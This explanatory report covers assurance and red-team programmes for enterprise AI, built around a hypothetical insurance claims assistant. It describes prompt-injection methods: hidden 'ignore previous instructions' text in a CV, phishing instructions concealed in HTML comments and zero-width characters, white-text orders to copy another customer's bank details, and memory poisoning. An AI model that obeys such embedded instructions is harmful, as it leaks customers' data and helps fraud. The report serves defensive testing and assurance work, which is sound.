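# Building user and regulator trust in enterprise AI systems: assurance functions and red-team programmes

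## What assurance and red-teaming mean for AI used by companies

Companies use AI to answer customers, summarise documents, write code and screen job applicants. An enterprise AI system is an AI product that an organisation uses inside its own work, with access to its data, its customers or its software tools. Most such systems now run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Usually, neither the buyer nor the buyer's regulators can inspect the system fully. Both rely on assurance, meaning evidence about a system and a judgement based on that evidence, provided to someone who cannot check the system alone.

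NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses "assurance" in a similar way in its catalogue of controls, which are safeguards such as a password rule or a second signature on a payment. It describes assurance as "the measure of confidence in the security or privacy capability" that the controls provide, as distinct from how strong the controls are. A buyer who has seen no test of a mail filter has no assurance, even if the filter stops every malicious message.

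Red-teaming is one way to produce the evidence. It means trying to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses before others do.

### The claims assistant

An insurer might buy a claims assistant from a software company. The assistant reads mail in the claims inbox, looks up customer files, and drafts and sends replies. A policyholder who asks whether the photographs of a dented car have arrived gets an answer within a minute. Claims handlers can correct drafts, but the assistant sends routine replies without waiting for them. It needs permission to read the inbox, search the customer database and send mail from the insurer's address, and anyone who knows that address can send it text to read.

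Under the European Union's AI Act, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act's 2026 amendments did not change either definition, as the current text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

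One organisation can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so an insurer whose own engineers built the assistant would be both if it ran the assistant under its own name. Often another company is involved, such as an AI laboratory that licenses its language model to the software company. The software company is still the provider of the finished assistant (the Act's term is "downstream provider"), although it may know little about how the laboratory trained the model.

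### What security, privacy and compliance each protect

Assurance functions are the teams that check a product they did not build. In most companies these are security, privacy and compliance.

Security guards against attackers. For the claims assistant, the security team wants to know whether an outsider could take control of it or steal the credentials it uses to open the database.

Privacy means protecting personal data, and it can fail without an attack. For example, the assistant might confuse two customers called John Smith and harm one by quoting his medical report to the other. The privacy team also asks whether the assistant needs to see medical reports at all, and how long copies stay in its logs.

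The compliance team makes sure the company meets its legal duties and keeps the records to prove it. If a regulator asks eighteen months later why a claimant received a particular letter, the team needs the original message, the version of the assistant that answered it, the test results for that version and the name of whoever approved its use.

Organisations often run security and privacy as separate programmes. With its control catalogue, NIST offers an optional tool to help the two programmes work out how closely they must collaborate on each control. That collaboration is much harder to avoid when an AI system reads text from strangers and acts on it, because such a system is exposed to an attack known as prompt injection.

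### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, which the system then follows as if its user had given them. A recruiter's software might use a language model to score a CV against a job's requirements. If the candidate has added invisible text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, the model may well do so. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

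The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that by sending the user's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one stretch of text, and only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both make the model harder to attack this way, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop such attacks completely.

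The resulting advice is to limit what a deceived model can do. In the worst case, an injection is equivalent to giving the attacker the system's tools. One simple rule, which David C takes from a discussion between two developers, is that a model should have only a party's privileges while processing that party's text. The claims assistant breaks this rule because it reads mail from anyone and can open customer files. It is useful to the insurer because it does both.

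Criminals already use prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on research by the security company Barracuda into emails that contain a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI that summarises the inbox. In one invoice email, the AI was instructed to add a false priority action changing a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. The senders hid such text in HTML comments, invisible styling, encoded data and zero-width characters. The research is good evidence that these attacks happen, but Barracuda sells protection against them and did not say how widespread the campaign was.

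Now suppose the claims inbox receives a question about a cracked windscreen. The email also contains an instruction, hidden below the signature in white text on a white background, to find another policyholder's file and copy the home address and bank details into the reply. If the assistant obeys, an outsider has used the insurer's access to its database, which is a security failure. Personal data has also reached a stranger, which is a privacy failure. The insurer may have a legal duty to report the disclosure and show what it had done to prevent it, which is a matter for compliance. Yet each team could have done its usual work properly. No password leaked and no server was open to the internet. The privacy team had approved the use of customer files for answering customers, and compliance had a signed contract and a completed risk assessment.

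### Red-teaming, findings and release

NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often with the developers' help and under controlled conditions. This is broader than the usual meaning in computer security, where a red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security, according to NIST's *red team* entry. An AI tester need not play an adversary. Microsoft's AI red team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). Someone testing the claims assistant might write as a fraudster, then as a recent widow asking about her husband's policy.

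What the tester brings back is a finding: a recorded weakness, with the conditions under which it appears and the harm it could cause. Microsoft's team describes each one by the system, the actor, the steps of the attack, the weakness and the impact, and Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an email assistant that a scammer's hidden text induces to show a malicious link. For the windscreen email, the record might look like this:

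- System: the claims assistant, connected to a test copy of the customer database.
- Actor: a fraudster with an email account and no access to the insurer's network.
- Procedure: send a claim enquiry containing invisible text that orders a search for a named customer and asks for the contents of the file.
- Weakness: the model follows instructions in incoming mail, and the database accepts any search the assistant makes, whoever wrote the email.
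- Impact: a stranger receives a customer's address and bank details.

The system has two weaknesses. Nobody knows how to remove the model's tendency to follow instructions in the mail, but a programmer can restrict the database search to the sender's file. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies the risk, and the product team has to develop the remedy.

A release gate is a point in development that a product may pass only when it meets stated conditions. For instance, the software company might withhold the assistant from customers until it has fixed every known flaw that exposes personal data. The engineers restrict the search, and the red team repeats the attack. When the reply no longer contains anyone else's details, the assistant passes the gate.

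Residual risk is the risk that remains after fixes and safeguards, and a named person has to accept or refuse it. For example, a criminal who has broken into a policyholder's mailbox can still write from that address and ask for the contents of the file. The head of claims at the insurer might accept this risk as it stands, or might insist that an employee approve every reply containing bank details. David C argues that security teams and risk owners should expect prompt injection to remain a residual risk whatever product they buy, and that a system which cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

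Deciding whether to accept a risk is hard because a single finding provides much more evidence about the severity of a harm than about its probability, and the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that language models are probabilistic, so testers who have produced a harmful response once may not know how likely the same prompt is to produce it again.

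### Penetration testing, benchmarks and audits

People often use "red-teaming" loosely for several kinds of checking that answer different questions.

In a penetration test, assessors work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features, according to one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry. NIST's control catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, describes a red-team exercise as an extension of penetration testing that also examines the organisation's security and privacy as a whole and its ability to defend itself, and that may include deceiving staff. A penetration tester might attack the claims assistant's login page, while a red team would look for any way a fraudster could get a customer's bank details, including breaking into the server, misleading the assistant or telephoning a claims handler.

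Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that the line between the two is still unsettled in AI work. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, found that an AI video service ran outdated video software through which an attacker could reach internal resources, a conventional vulnerability that any good penetration tester would have reported.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, so buyers can easily compare models. But it can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of, and it takes little account of where the system will be used. Red-teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm and problems specific to one setting. For example, a benchmark might show that a model resists most of a thousand standard injection messages without revealing that a particular insurer's assistant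 trusts any email that quotes a valid claim number.

An auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and concludes whether the organisation meets them. At the software company, an auditor would check whether the red-team exercises took place as its policy requires and whether someone dealt with the findings. SOC 2 reports, which are accountants' opinions on a company's controls, and certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, result from examinations of this general kind. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) repeat earlier writers' warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. This seems right, because an engineer who expects a verdict has a reason to keep quiet about the part of the system that worries them, which is the part a red team needs to hear about.

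### From war games to language models

Red-teaming began in the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union. Gillespie and colleagues trace the colour to that enemy, though the Prussian game suggests it is older. They also mention a similar but much earlier role, the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. A red team may be tempted to go easy on the organisation that employs it, and military writers recognised this risk. A US doctrine note, described in FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, recommends that red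 teams be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, with a different chain of approval for their work.

Red-teaming came to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess classified systems. Similar groups were also called "tiger teams". Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for traditional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models. The practice spread very quickly after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make leading language models produce harmful output. In October of that year a US executive order, since rescinded, mentioned red-teaming eight times and required developers of the riskiest models to share their results with the government. By then testers were looking for hateful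 or discriminatory text as well as ways to break in, although Majumdar and colleagues complain that the work has come to focus too much on the model and too little on everything around it.

### Who needs the assurance

Gillespie and colleagues note that red-teaming also serves to reassure the public, governments and investors. People who need assurance about an enterprise system have more specific decisions to make.

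The customer's purchasing team decides before anyone has used the product. At the insurer, this team probably includes a buyer, a lawyer and someone from each assurance function. They must decide whether to sign, whether to connect the assistant to the whole customer database or only to claims that are still open, and who pays if it leaks something. Most of their information comes from the vendor, which wants the sale. A red-team report on the language model alone would help them only a little, because the windscreen attack depends on the connection to the database.

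The end user is the claims handler, who had no part in the purchase but decides many times a day whether to rely on a particular draft. A handler who trusts the assistant too much lets a wrong reply go out, and one who trusts it too little rereads every email and saves the insurer no time. Knowing that the assistant tends to go wrong when one email mentions two policies would help with this decision more than a certificate on the provider's website, which is little use here.

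A regulator has to decide whether the companies have met their legal duties, and whether to demand more evidence or order a change. More than one regulator may take an interest in the same assistant, including a data protection authority, an insurance supervisor and, under the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act also provides for a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A regulator may get involved long after the sale, but the sales documents can still matter. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in materials that include the instructions for use, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials".

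## Why a buyer or regulator should believe a company's tests of its own product

Suppose two software companies offer the insurer a claims assistant at the same price. Each says its own red team attacked the product and that it fixed every serious finding. One company spent four months on this and the other spent an afternoon. Their sales documents look much the same, so the insurer cannot tell which company did more work.

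### When the seller knows more than the buyer

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account of this problem, uses the example of used cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car) and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average car on offer gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw their cars.

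Akerlof's numerical example is the extreme case, in which no car is sold. The quality of the cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so a buyer values one at 0.75 and will not pay 1. Every other price fails for the same reason.

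Akerlof therefore counts the honest business that dishonesty drives out as part of its cost, along with the losses of the people it cheats. The careful software company has paid its testers for four months and cannot charge the insurer for their work, so it may eventually test less.

The market for business software has not collapsed, so buyers must have some reason to trust sellers. Akerlof lists several remedies: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again; and licences and other certificates of competence. An AI vendor can offer all of these. It might promise in the contract to pay for any leak, but that promise is worth no more than the vendor's assets, and payment cannot make a policyholder's medical report private again.

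The comparison with cars is inexact because someone who has driven a car for years knows its faults, while a software company may not know that its assistant has a serious flaw until somebody attacks it. Red-teaming helps the company find such flaws, but it also widens the gap between what the company and the buyer know unless the company shares the results.

### Claims that cost something to make

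*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when a buyer can believe a seller's claim, using the example of workers selling their labour. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot see which are which. Each unit of education takes effort equivalent to 1 in pay for the less productive applicants and 0.5 for the more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Only the more productive applicants enrol, because the extra pay of 1 outweighs their effort of 0.75 but not the 1.5 required of the less productive. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example does not make anyone better at the job.

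The signal works because weaker applicants find it harder to acquire. If it were equally hard for everyone, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. In some versions of Spence's model, everybody acquires the education because employers would assume that anyone without it was a weak applicant. The result is "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

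Any vendor can claim on its website, for free, that it red-teams its products. A certificate that depends mainly on written policies costs a careless vendor little more than a careful one. A vendor is more credible if it gives hostile testers access to the assistant with its database connected and agrees beforehand to show customers whatever the testers find, because a careless vendor that did this would have to make expensive repairs or lose sales. Unlike the schooling in Spence's example, those repairs also improve the product.

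In Spence's model of job-market signalling, employers learn how productive people are after hiring them and correct their beliefs. An insurer may never discover that its AI assistant sent a file to a stranger. Uninformative signals could therefore last longer in the market for AI than in the market for labour.

### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

A good report is informative if a flawed system is much less likely than a sound one to receive it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

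P(flaw | pass) = P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ [P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(pass | sound) × P(sound)]

Here P means probability and the vertical bar means "given". In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 300 have a serious flaw. On a strict test, 20% of the flawed systems and 90% of the sound ones pass. On a lax test, 90% of the flawed systems and 98% of the sound ones pass.

| | Strict test | Lax test |
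|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems that pass | 60 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Sound systems that pass | 630 of 700 | 686 of 700 |
| Chance that a system which passed is flawed | 60 in 690, about 9% | 270 in 956, about 28% |

Before any test, the insurer faces a 30% chance of buying a flawed system. A pass in the strict test cuts that to about 9%, while a pass in the lax test hardly changes it. In both cases, the vendor could truthfully say that its product had passed a red-team test.

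A system that fails even the lax test is probably flawed, since 30 of the 44 systems that fail it are. But vendors do not advertise failures. Suppose a vendor commissions the strict test three times, changes nothing in between, and shows customers only a pass. If the results are independent, about 49% of flawed systems will pass at least once, and a system with a pass to show will have a 17% chance of a serious flaw, instead of the 9% chance after passing a single test. So the insurer should ask how many tests there were and what the vendor changed after each failure. A regulator can use the same arithmetic to decide whose reports to accept and whose products to examine itself.

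### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the tester

Skilled testers may still pass a flawed system if the person who wants to launch it sets their budget, chooses what they may attack or can end their contract. Independence lowers the share of flawed systems that get a good report. To judge how independent the testers are, a buyer can ask who appointed them, who pays them and who can dismiss them.

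Many large companies already divide the work of checking with these questions in mind. They usually follow the Three Lines Model (2020, updated 2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association. The first line makes and delivers the product and manages its risks. The second line consists of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first on matters such as security, legal compliance or quality. The third line, internal audit, assesses how well everyone else manages risk and answers to the board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the chief auditor without managers present.

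An internal red team usually belongs in the second line, because it did not build the claims assistant. Developers who attack their own code before handing it over are doing first-line work, however skilled they are. The red team's head still probably reports to a security chief, who reports to a chief executive who wants the assistant to sell. The IIA lists testing among second-line tasks and describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A reporting line to the board makes them more independent, and some regulators require one.

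Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposes that internal audit, the third line, also engage a red team before or after release to check whether the first two lines have missed anything. This only works if the auditors stay out of everyday testing. Under the IIA's model, auditors do not vouch for anything they run or have recently run, so if the chief auditor ran the red-team programme, the board would need a qualified outsider to assess it.

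### Testers inside and outside the company

The best argument for inside testers is that they find more. They can read the source code and logs, and they may know about past shortcuts, such as an engineer letting the claims assistant search the whole customer database to meet a deadline. They can test a new version the day it is ready and retest it soon after a repair. An outsider might have two weeks and an ordinary login. Schuett notes that external auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and that their audits typically cover a single point in time. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), the risks from models that developers use internally before release remained largely outside the scope of external assurance.

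Outside testers have fewer conflicts of interest. An employee who delays a launch may annoy the people who decide on promotions, while an outside firm with many clients depends less on any one of them. Even honest insiders can miss problems. Schuett reports earlier criticisms that second-line teams are too close to the people who earn the profits and adopt their attitude to risk, and that they may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. If everyone at the software company assumes the claims inbox will receive only claims, it may take an outsider to test it with something else.

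Reporting to the board reduces insiders' conflicts of interest but does not remove them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues for such a function but warns that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognise practices that do not work. Outsiders can have conflicts too. If the vendor's product manager chooses the outside firm, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, the firm may be less independent than an internal auditor whom only the board can dismiss.

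An inside team's lack of independence can cancel out the benefit of its better access. Suppose an inside team finds the flaw in 90% of flawed systems, but managers keep a third of those findings out of the report that customers see. An outside team finds the flaw in only 60% and reports every one. Either way, 40% of flawed systems get a clean report. If 90% of sound systems do too, and 30% of all systems are flawed as before, a system with a clean report has a 16% chance of having a serious flaw. The company with the inside team knows about more of its flaws and can repair them if it wants to. But its customers can't learn how many findings the managers removed, whereas they can ask an outside firm how long it had for testing and what it had access to. This is a good reason to have insiders look for flaws and outsiders check whether the insiders' reports are complete.

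### Rituals of verification

All this assumes that people learn something from checking, and the accounting scholar Michael Power had doubts about that. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (Power, 1999) described the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as audits spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they examine the records and procedures that surround it, and organisations learn to produce records that are easy to examine. This means a hospital can pass such an audit without anyone checking whether its patients recover.

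The same could happen to red-teaming. If an auditor counts the exercises a software company has held and the findings it has closed, the company can score best, without lying, by holding many short exercises that produce findings it can close quickly. A finding like the hidden text in the windscreen email would score badly under this system, because it takes time to discover and nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness.

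In an article for The Independent, Power accepted that demanding audits are needed because fraud and waste are strong tendencies without strict outside oversight. He complained that Britain had extended a narrow kind of audit too far and let it displace other forms of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, objects that Power treats very different practices as one thing. The objection has some force here because a tester who tries to steal a customer's file either gets it or doesn't, so this kind of test is harder to turn into a ritual than a review of documents.

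The other reply to Power is that a check can deter people even when it misses a lot. Becker's economic theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. Raising either the chance of being caught or the punishment should therefore reduce offending. Suppose a vendor would save £200,000 by hiding a finding, and would lose £3 million in fines and contracts if it were caught. A 10% chance of being caught makes the expected loss £300,000, which is enough to deter a vendor that cares only about money.

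In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether the threat of an audit deters theft in 608 Indonesian villages about to build government-funded roads. Olken told a random selection of villages in advance that government auditors would inspect their project, raising the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate each road's actual cost and compared it with the village's reported spending. The threat reduced the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points. However, most of what the auditors found was procedural, and almost 20% of spending was still unaccounted for in the audited villages. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, possibly as a substitute for stealing.

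Power might have seen the auditors' paperwork in those villages as a ritual, but it still saved money. However, Olken made the audits practically certain, so the experiment does not show that a 10% chance of an audit would be enough. Deterrence also affects only people's choices, so it could stop a manager from burying a finding or cancelling a test, but it does nothing about a flaw nobody at the company has noticed.

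### What theory cannot settle

Theory can't supply any of the three numbers the Bayesian calculation needs. If 60% of systems had a serious flaw instead of 30%, a system that passed the same strict test would still have a 25% chance of being seriously flawed. Theory also can't show how often managers put pressure on inside testers or how far outside testers favour whoever pays them. For the first we need the testers' own accounts, and for the second, field evidence on auditors' pay. Field evidence on trust seals could similarly show whether careless sellers are in fact less likely to display them.

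Even the case for the Three Lines Model rests mostly on plausibility. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which three-quarters of internal auditors reported that their organisations followed the model, but could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units.

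## How companies organise internal red-teaming: their own accounts

Several companies have published accounts of how they attack their own AI products to test them, and Microsoft's are the most detailed. Each company chose what to publish, and none compares its products with similar ones that were not tested this way. The accounts are therefore good evidence of how companies organise the work, but not that it makes products safer.

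Suppose the software company that makes the claims assistant copies Microsoft's programme. Companies divide the work among security, privacy and compliance in different ways, but at this one all three have a role in every step.

### Listing the systems and choosing what to test

The programme starts with an inventory, because a company can't test a system it doesn't know it has. The first core requirement of Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, is that a team "know" its technology, including which features and uses need closer assessment (*Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2026). The inventory entry for the claims assistant would name the language model, its version and the person responsible for the product. The security team would add the systems the assistant connects to and the credentials it holds. The privacy team would add the customer records it can open,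 and the compliance team would list the countries where customers will use it, because these determine which laws apply.

Few companies have enough testers to attack every system. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a new product, and the answers determine which requirements it must meet. The company conducts what it calls a Sensitive Use review if the product's foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A claims assistant that told people whether the insurer would pay for their surgery would probably trigger a review, while one that only confirmed the arrival of photographs might not.

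A system's ability to act can also be enough to trigger a review. Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers, because it carries out tasks itself. Our software company might also require a security review when a product gains a new tool, a privacy review when it handles a new kind of personal data, and a compliance review when it enters a new country. Otherwise the company could test a version that only drafts replies and later sell, without further review, one that sends them.

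According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company's central AI Red Team attacks only the highest-risk systems before release. Its professional testers work independently of the product teams. Product teams also attack their own systems, using tools and guidance from the experts.

### The threat model and the rules of engagement

A threat model describes who might cause harm through a system, how they could do it and what would follow. Microsoft's red team uses a threat model with five headings, under which it also records its findings: system, actor, attack steps, weakness and impact. It describes the attack steps at three levels of detail. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, techniques are the methods used at each stage, and procedures are the exact steps needed to reproduce it.

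Impact comes last in this scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting there and working backwards, because the findings are then more likely to concern harms that matter in practice. The software company might start with "a stranger learns where a customer lives". Security staff list the ways an outsider could cause this, such as hidden text in an email or a stolen password. The privacy team adds ways that need no attacker, such as a reply sent to an email account that the customer now shares. Compliance adds harms that nobody would notice by reading the replies. For example, the assistant might treat a formal complaint as a routine question, and the insurer would then miss the legal deadline for answering it.

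Microsoft's newer method for AI systems that act on their own also covers misuse of tools, escalation of permissions, interference between agents and memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets the system to remember something false. For example, a fraudster could email the claims assistant in March to "confirm" a customer's new bank account, then wait for the customer's claim in June to be paid into it. More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's workshops on the method.

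Before the attacks begin, the testers and the system's owners agree on rules of engagement, written limits on what the testers may attack and how. For the claims assistant, the security team lists the permitted servers and provides a contact to call if a test breaks something. The privacy team requires a database of invented customers, since a successful attack on the real one would itself disclose personal data. The compliance team checks that the contract with the AI laboratory allows such testing and records who authorised the tests.

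*NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction* explains that the chip company defines the systems in scope and the required activities in advance, partly to keep its testers from straying into other areas. Narrow rules also limit what a clean result can prove. For example, if an insurer's testers may not telephone claims handlers, their report provides no evidence about an attacker who does.

### Testing by hand and by machine

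NVIDIA's red team includes data scientists and specialists in breaking into computers. The company reasons that security testers are equipped to find conventional technical flaws, machine-learning researchers to find weaknesses in models, and responsible-AI staff to examine harmful uses. It prefers to put these people on the same team or neighbouring ones because they learn from each other.

The most useful recruit for red-teaming the claims assistant might be a claims handler, who knows that the claim number appears on every letter, so quoting it doesn't prove the writer's identity. Someone from privacy may notice that a village, an accident date and a car model can together identify a person even if no name is given. A compliance lawyer can spot a friendly sentence that commits the insurer to pay.

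*AI Red Teaming* (2024), from the customer-management software company Salesforce, describes a typical order of work. Testers might begin with a "smoke test", a quick check that the product works at all and has no obvious faults. Employees or outside experts then attack it by hand. In unstructured testing they choose their own targets, while in structured testing they work through one category of harm at a time or play an assigned character.

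The next step is "fuzzing", in which software generates random variations on attacks that have already worked for people, sends them to the product and marks each result as a pass or a fail. Automated testing lets Salesforce try thousands or tens of thousands of attacks and repeat them after a repair. But fuzzing starts from what people have found, so it will probably miss attacks that nobody has thought of.

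Microsoft also uses language models as testers. One model plays a hostile user and converses with the product. Another labels the replies according to policies written by human experts, and the system calculates the share that are harmful. Microsoft compares the labels with human ones and improves them as needed, although its researchers have found that common red-teaming metrics can lead to unreliable conclusions.

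Testing in stages can show how much each safeguard contributes. Microsoft first attacked its image generator MAI-Image-1 without external filters, and the model produced some harmful images. The team then switched on filters for prompts and images, tested again, and added detectors for some of the cases that still got through. Finally, it made the child-safety filter more sensitive and accepted that this would block some harmless pictures. The makers of the claims assistant could run their attacks with and without the restriction on database searches. If the results were the same, the restriction would not be stopping those attacks.

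Red teams can take some of their attacks from public sources. In a public contest that Microsoft hosted, more than 800 participants submitted over 200,000 prompts designed to take control of a simulated AI email client, and the prompts are now a public dataset. They are a good starting point for testing a claims assistant that reads email, but criminals can also read them and develop new attacks.

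Red Hat sells a package of automated tests and promotes it to teams without deep security expertise in each component. Microsoft and Salesforce both say that automation cannot replace human testers. Microsoft's view carries some weight because it also offers customers automated testing. In the summary of its 2025 paper, Microsoft says that language models can judge whether a reply contains hate speech but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

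### The written finding and the handover

A product engineer who receives a finding needs to be able to reproduce the failure. The claims assistant's answers vary, so the record must include the exact message, the model version and settings, and the number of attempts and successes. Security proposes a severity rating, for which Microsoft has published a scale. Privacy removes any real personal data from the transcript. Compliance decides how long to keep the record and who may read it, since someone could use it to attack the product.

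At Microsoft, the product team makes the repair, so the testers do not judge their own fixes. This causes a delay, and the engineers may block only the testers' exact wording and leave the weakness in place. Microsoft therefore recommends "break-fix cycles", or repeated rounds of attack, measurement and repair. When the makers of the claims assistant think they have fixed the windscreen attack, the testers should try again with a different email.

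The published account of Copilot Cowork shows most of these steps. Like the claims assistant, Cowork reads outside material and sends mail. The AI Red Team and the Sensitive Uses team identified the main risks: prompt injection, attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, harmful content and inaccurate work. The product team then ran its own tests and added safeguards. Cowork has only the permissions of the employee using it, and it asks for approval before it sends or changes anything unless the employee gave permission in the original instructions.

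Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks. In its case study, Microsoft does not give a baseline for this comparison or state how many attacks the team tried and how many succeeded. Customers can therefore learn which risks Microsoft considered, but not how often an attack on Cowork would still work.

### Three tests of the claims assistant

The software company might run these three tests, among others, before it offers the assistant to the insurer.

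| Function | Test | Harm sought | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Attach a repair estimate with hidden text telling the assistant to copy all later replies on the claim to another address | A criminal reads a customer's correspondence | The file, the assistant's version, a log of each email it sent, and the number of successes in 50 attempts |
| Privacy | Write as a policyholder who has separated from the joint policyholder, and ask for all the details on file | A violent former partner learns the other person's new address | The invented customer record, the reply, and a list of every field the assistant opened |
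| Compliance | Put a formal complaint in the last line of a question about a courtesy car | The insurer misses a legal deadline | The email, the time it arrived, where the assistant sent it, and the name of the person who should have received it |

In the privacy test, a genuine customer writes from their own email address and uses no technical trick, so a filter for malicious messages would have nothing to catch. Restricting the search to the sender's own file stopped the windscreen attack, but it would not help here because the couple share a file. The list of opened fields matters even if the reply is harmless, because it shows whether the assistant looked up an address it did not need.

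The insurer should repeat the tests after connecting the assistant to its own systems. For example, the software company might have tested with a database that stores each person's address separately, while the insurer keeps both addresses in one free-text note.

### Eight lessons from 100 products

In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues published what Microsoft's AI Red Team had learned from more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Most of the products were more than bare language models. Apps and features made up 45%, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. This matters to business customers, who mostly buy finished products. The paper draws eight lessons:

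1. Testers should understand what a system can do and where people will use it. A more capable model may be easier to attack in some ways: it can follow a harmful request written in an encoding that a weaker model can't read. The same model also poses different risks as a creative writing assistant than as a tool for summarising patients' records.
2. Simple attacks often work. Academic researchers have developed attacks that require calculations on a model's internal workings, but real attackers usually try something easier. One model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused illegal requests when the testers typed them, yet often complied when they placed the same kind of request on an image.
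3. Red-teaming should look for harms that existing benchmarks do not cover. The team combined a language model with software for recognising and producing speech, to find out whether the result could run a scam by voice without human help.
4. Automation allows a team to cover more ground. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT generates attacks, sends them and scores the responses, and it can repeat an attack many times against a model whose answers vary.
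5. People remain essential. They contribute specialist knowledge, familiarity with other languages and cultures, and emotional intelligence. The last of these mattered when the team examined how chatbots respond to users in distress.
6. Harms such as bias are common but hard to measure. The testers asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender, and looked at who appeared in each role.
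7. Language models bring new security risks and make existing ones worse. Testers should look for prompt injection, but also for outdated software and passwords left in the code.
8. The work is never finished. No product can be perfectly secure, so the practical aim is to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth.

The lessons are plausible, and several are inconvenient for a company that sells AI. But the paper supports them only with its authors' experience and five case studies they selected. It does not report how many of the 80 operations found a serious flaw, or how many of those flaws the product teams fixed. The first figure would have helped buyers judge how much assurance a pass provides.

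### From 67 operations to more than 100

Microsoft's AI Red Team conducted 67 operations in 2024, including attacks on every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every model in Microsoft's own Phi series. It conducted more than 100 in 2025. The 2025 paper covers work up to October 2024. If it counts operations in the same way, the team probably did most of that work in 2024.

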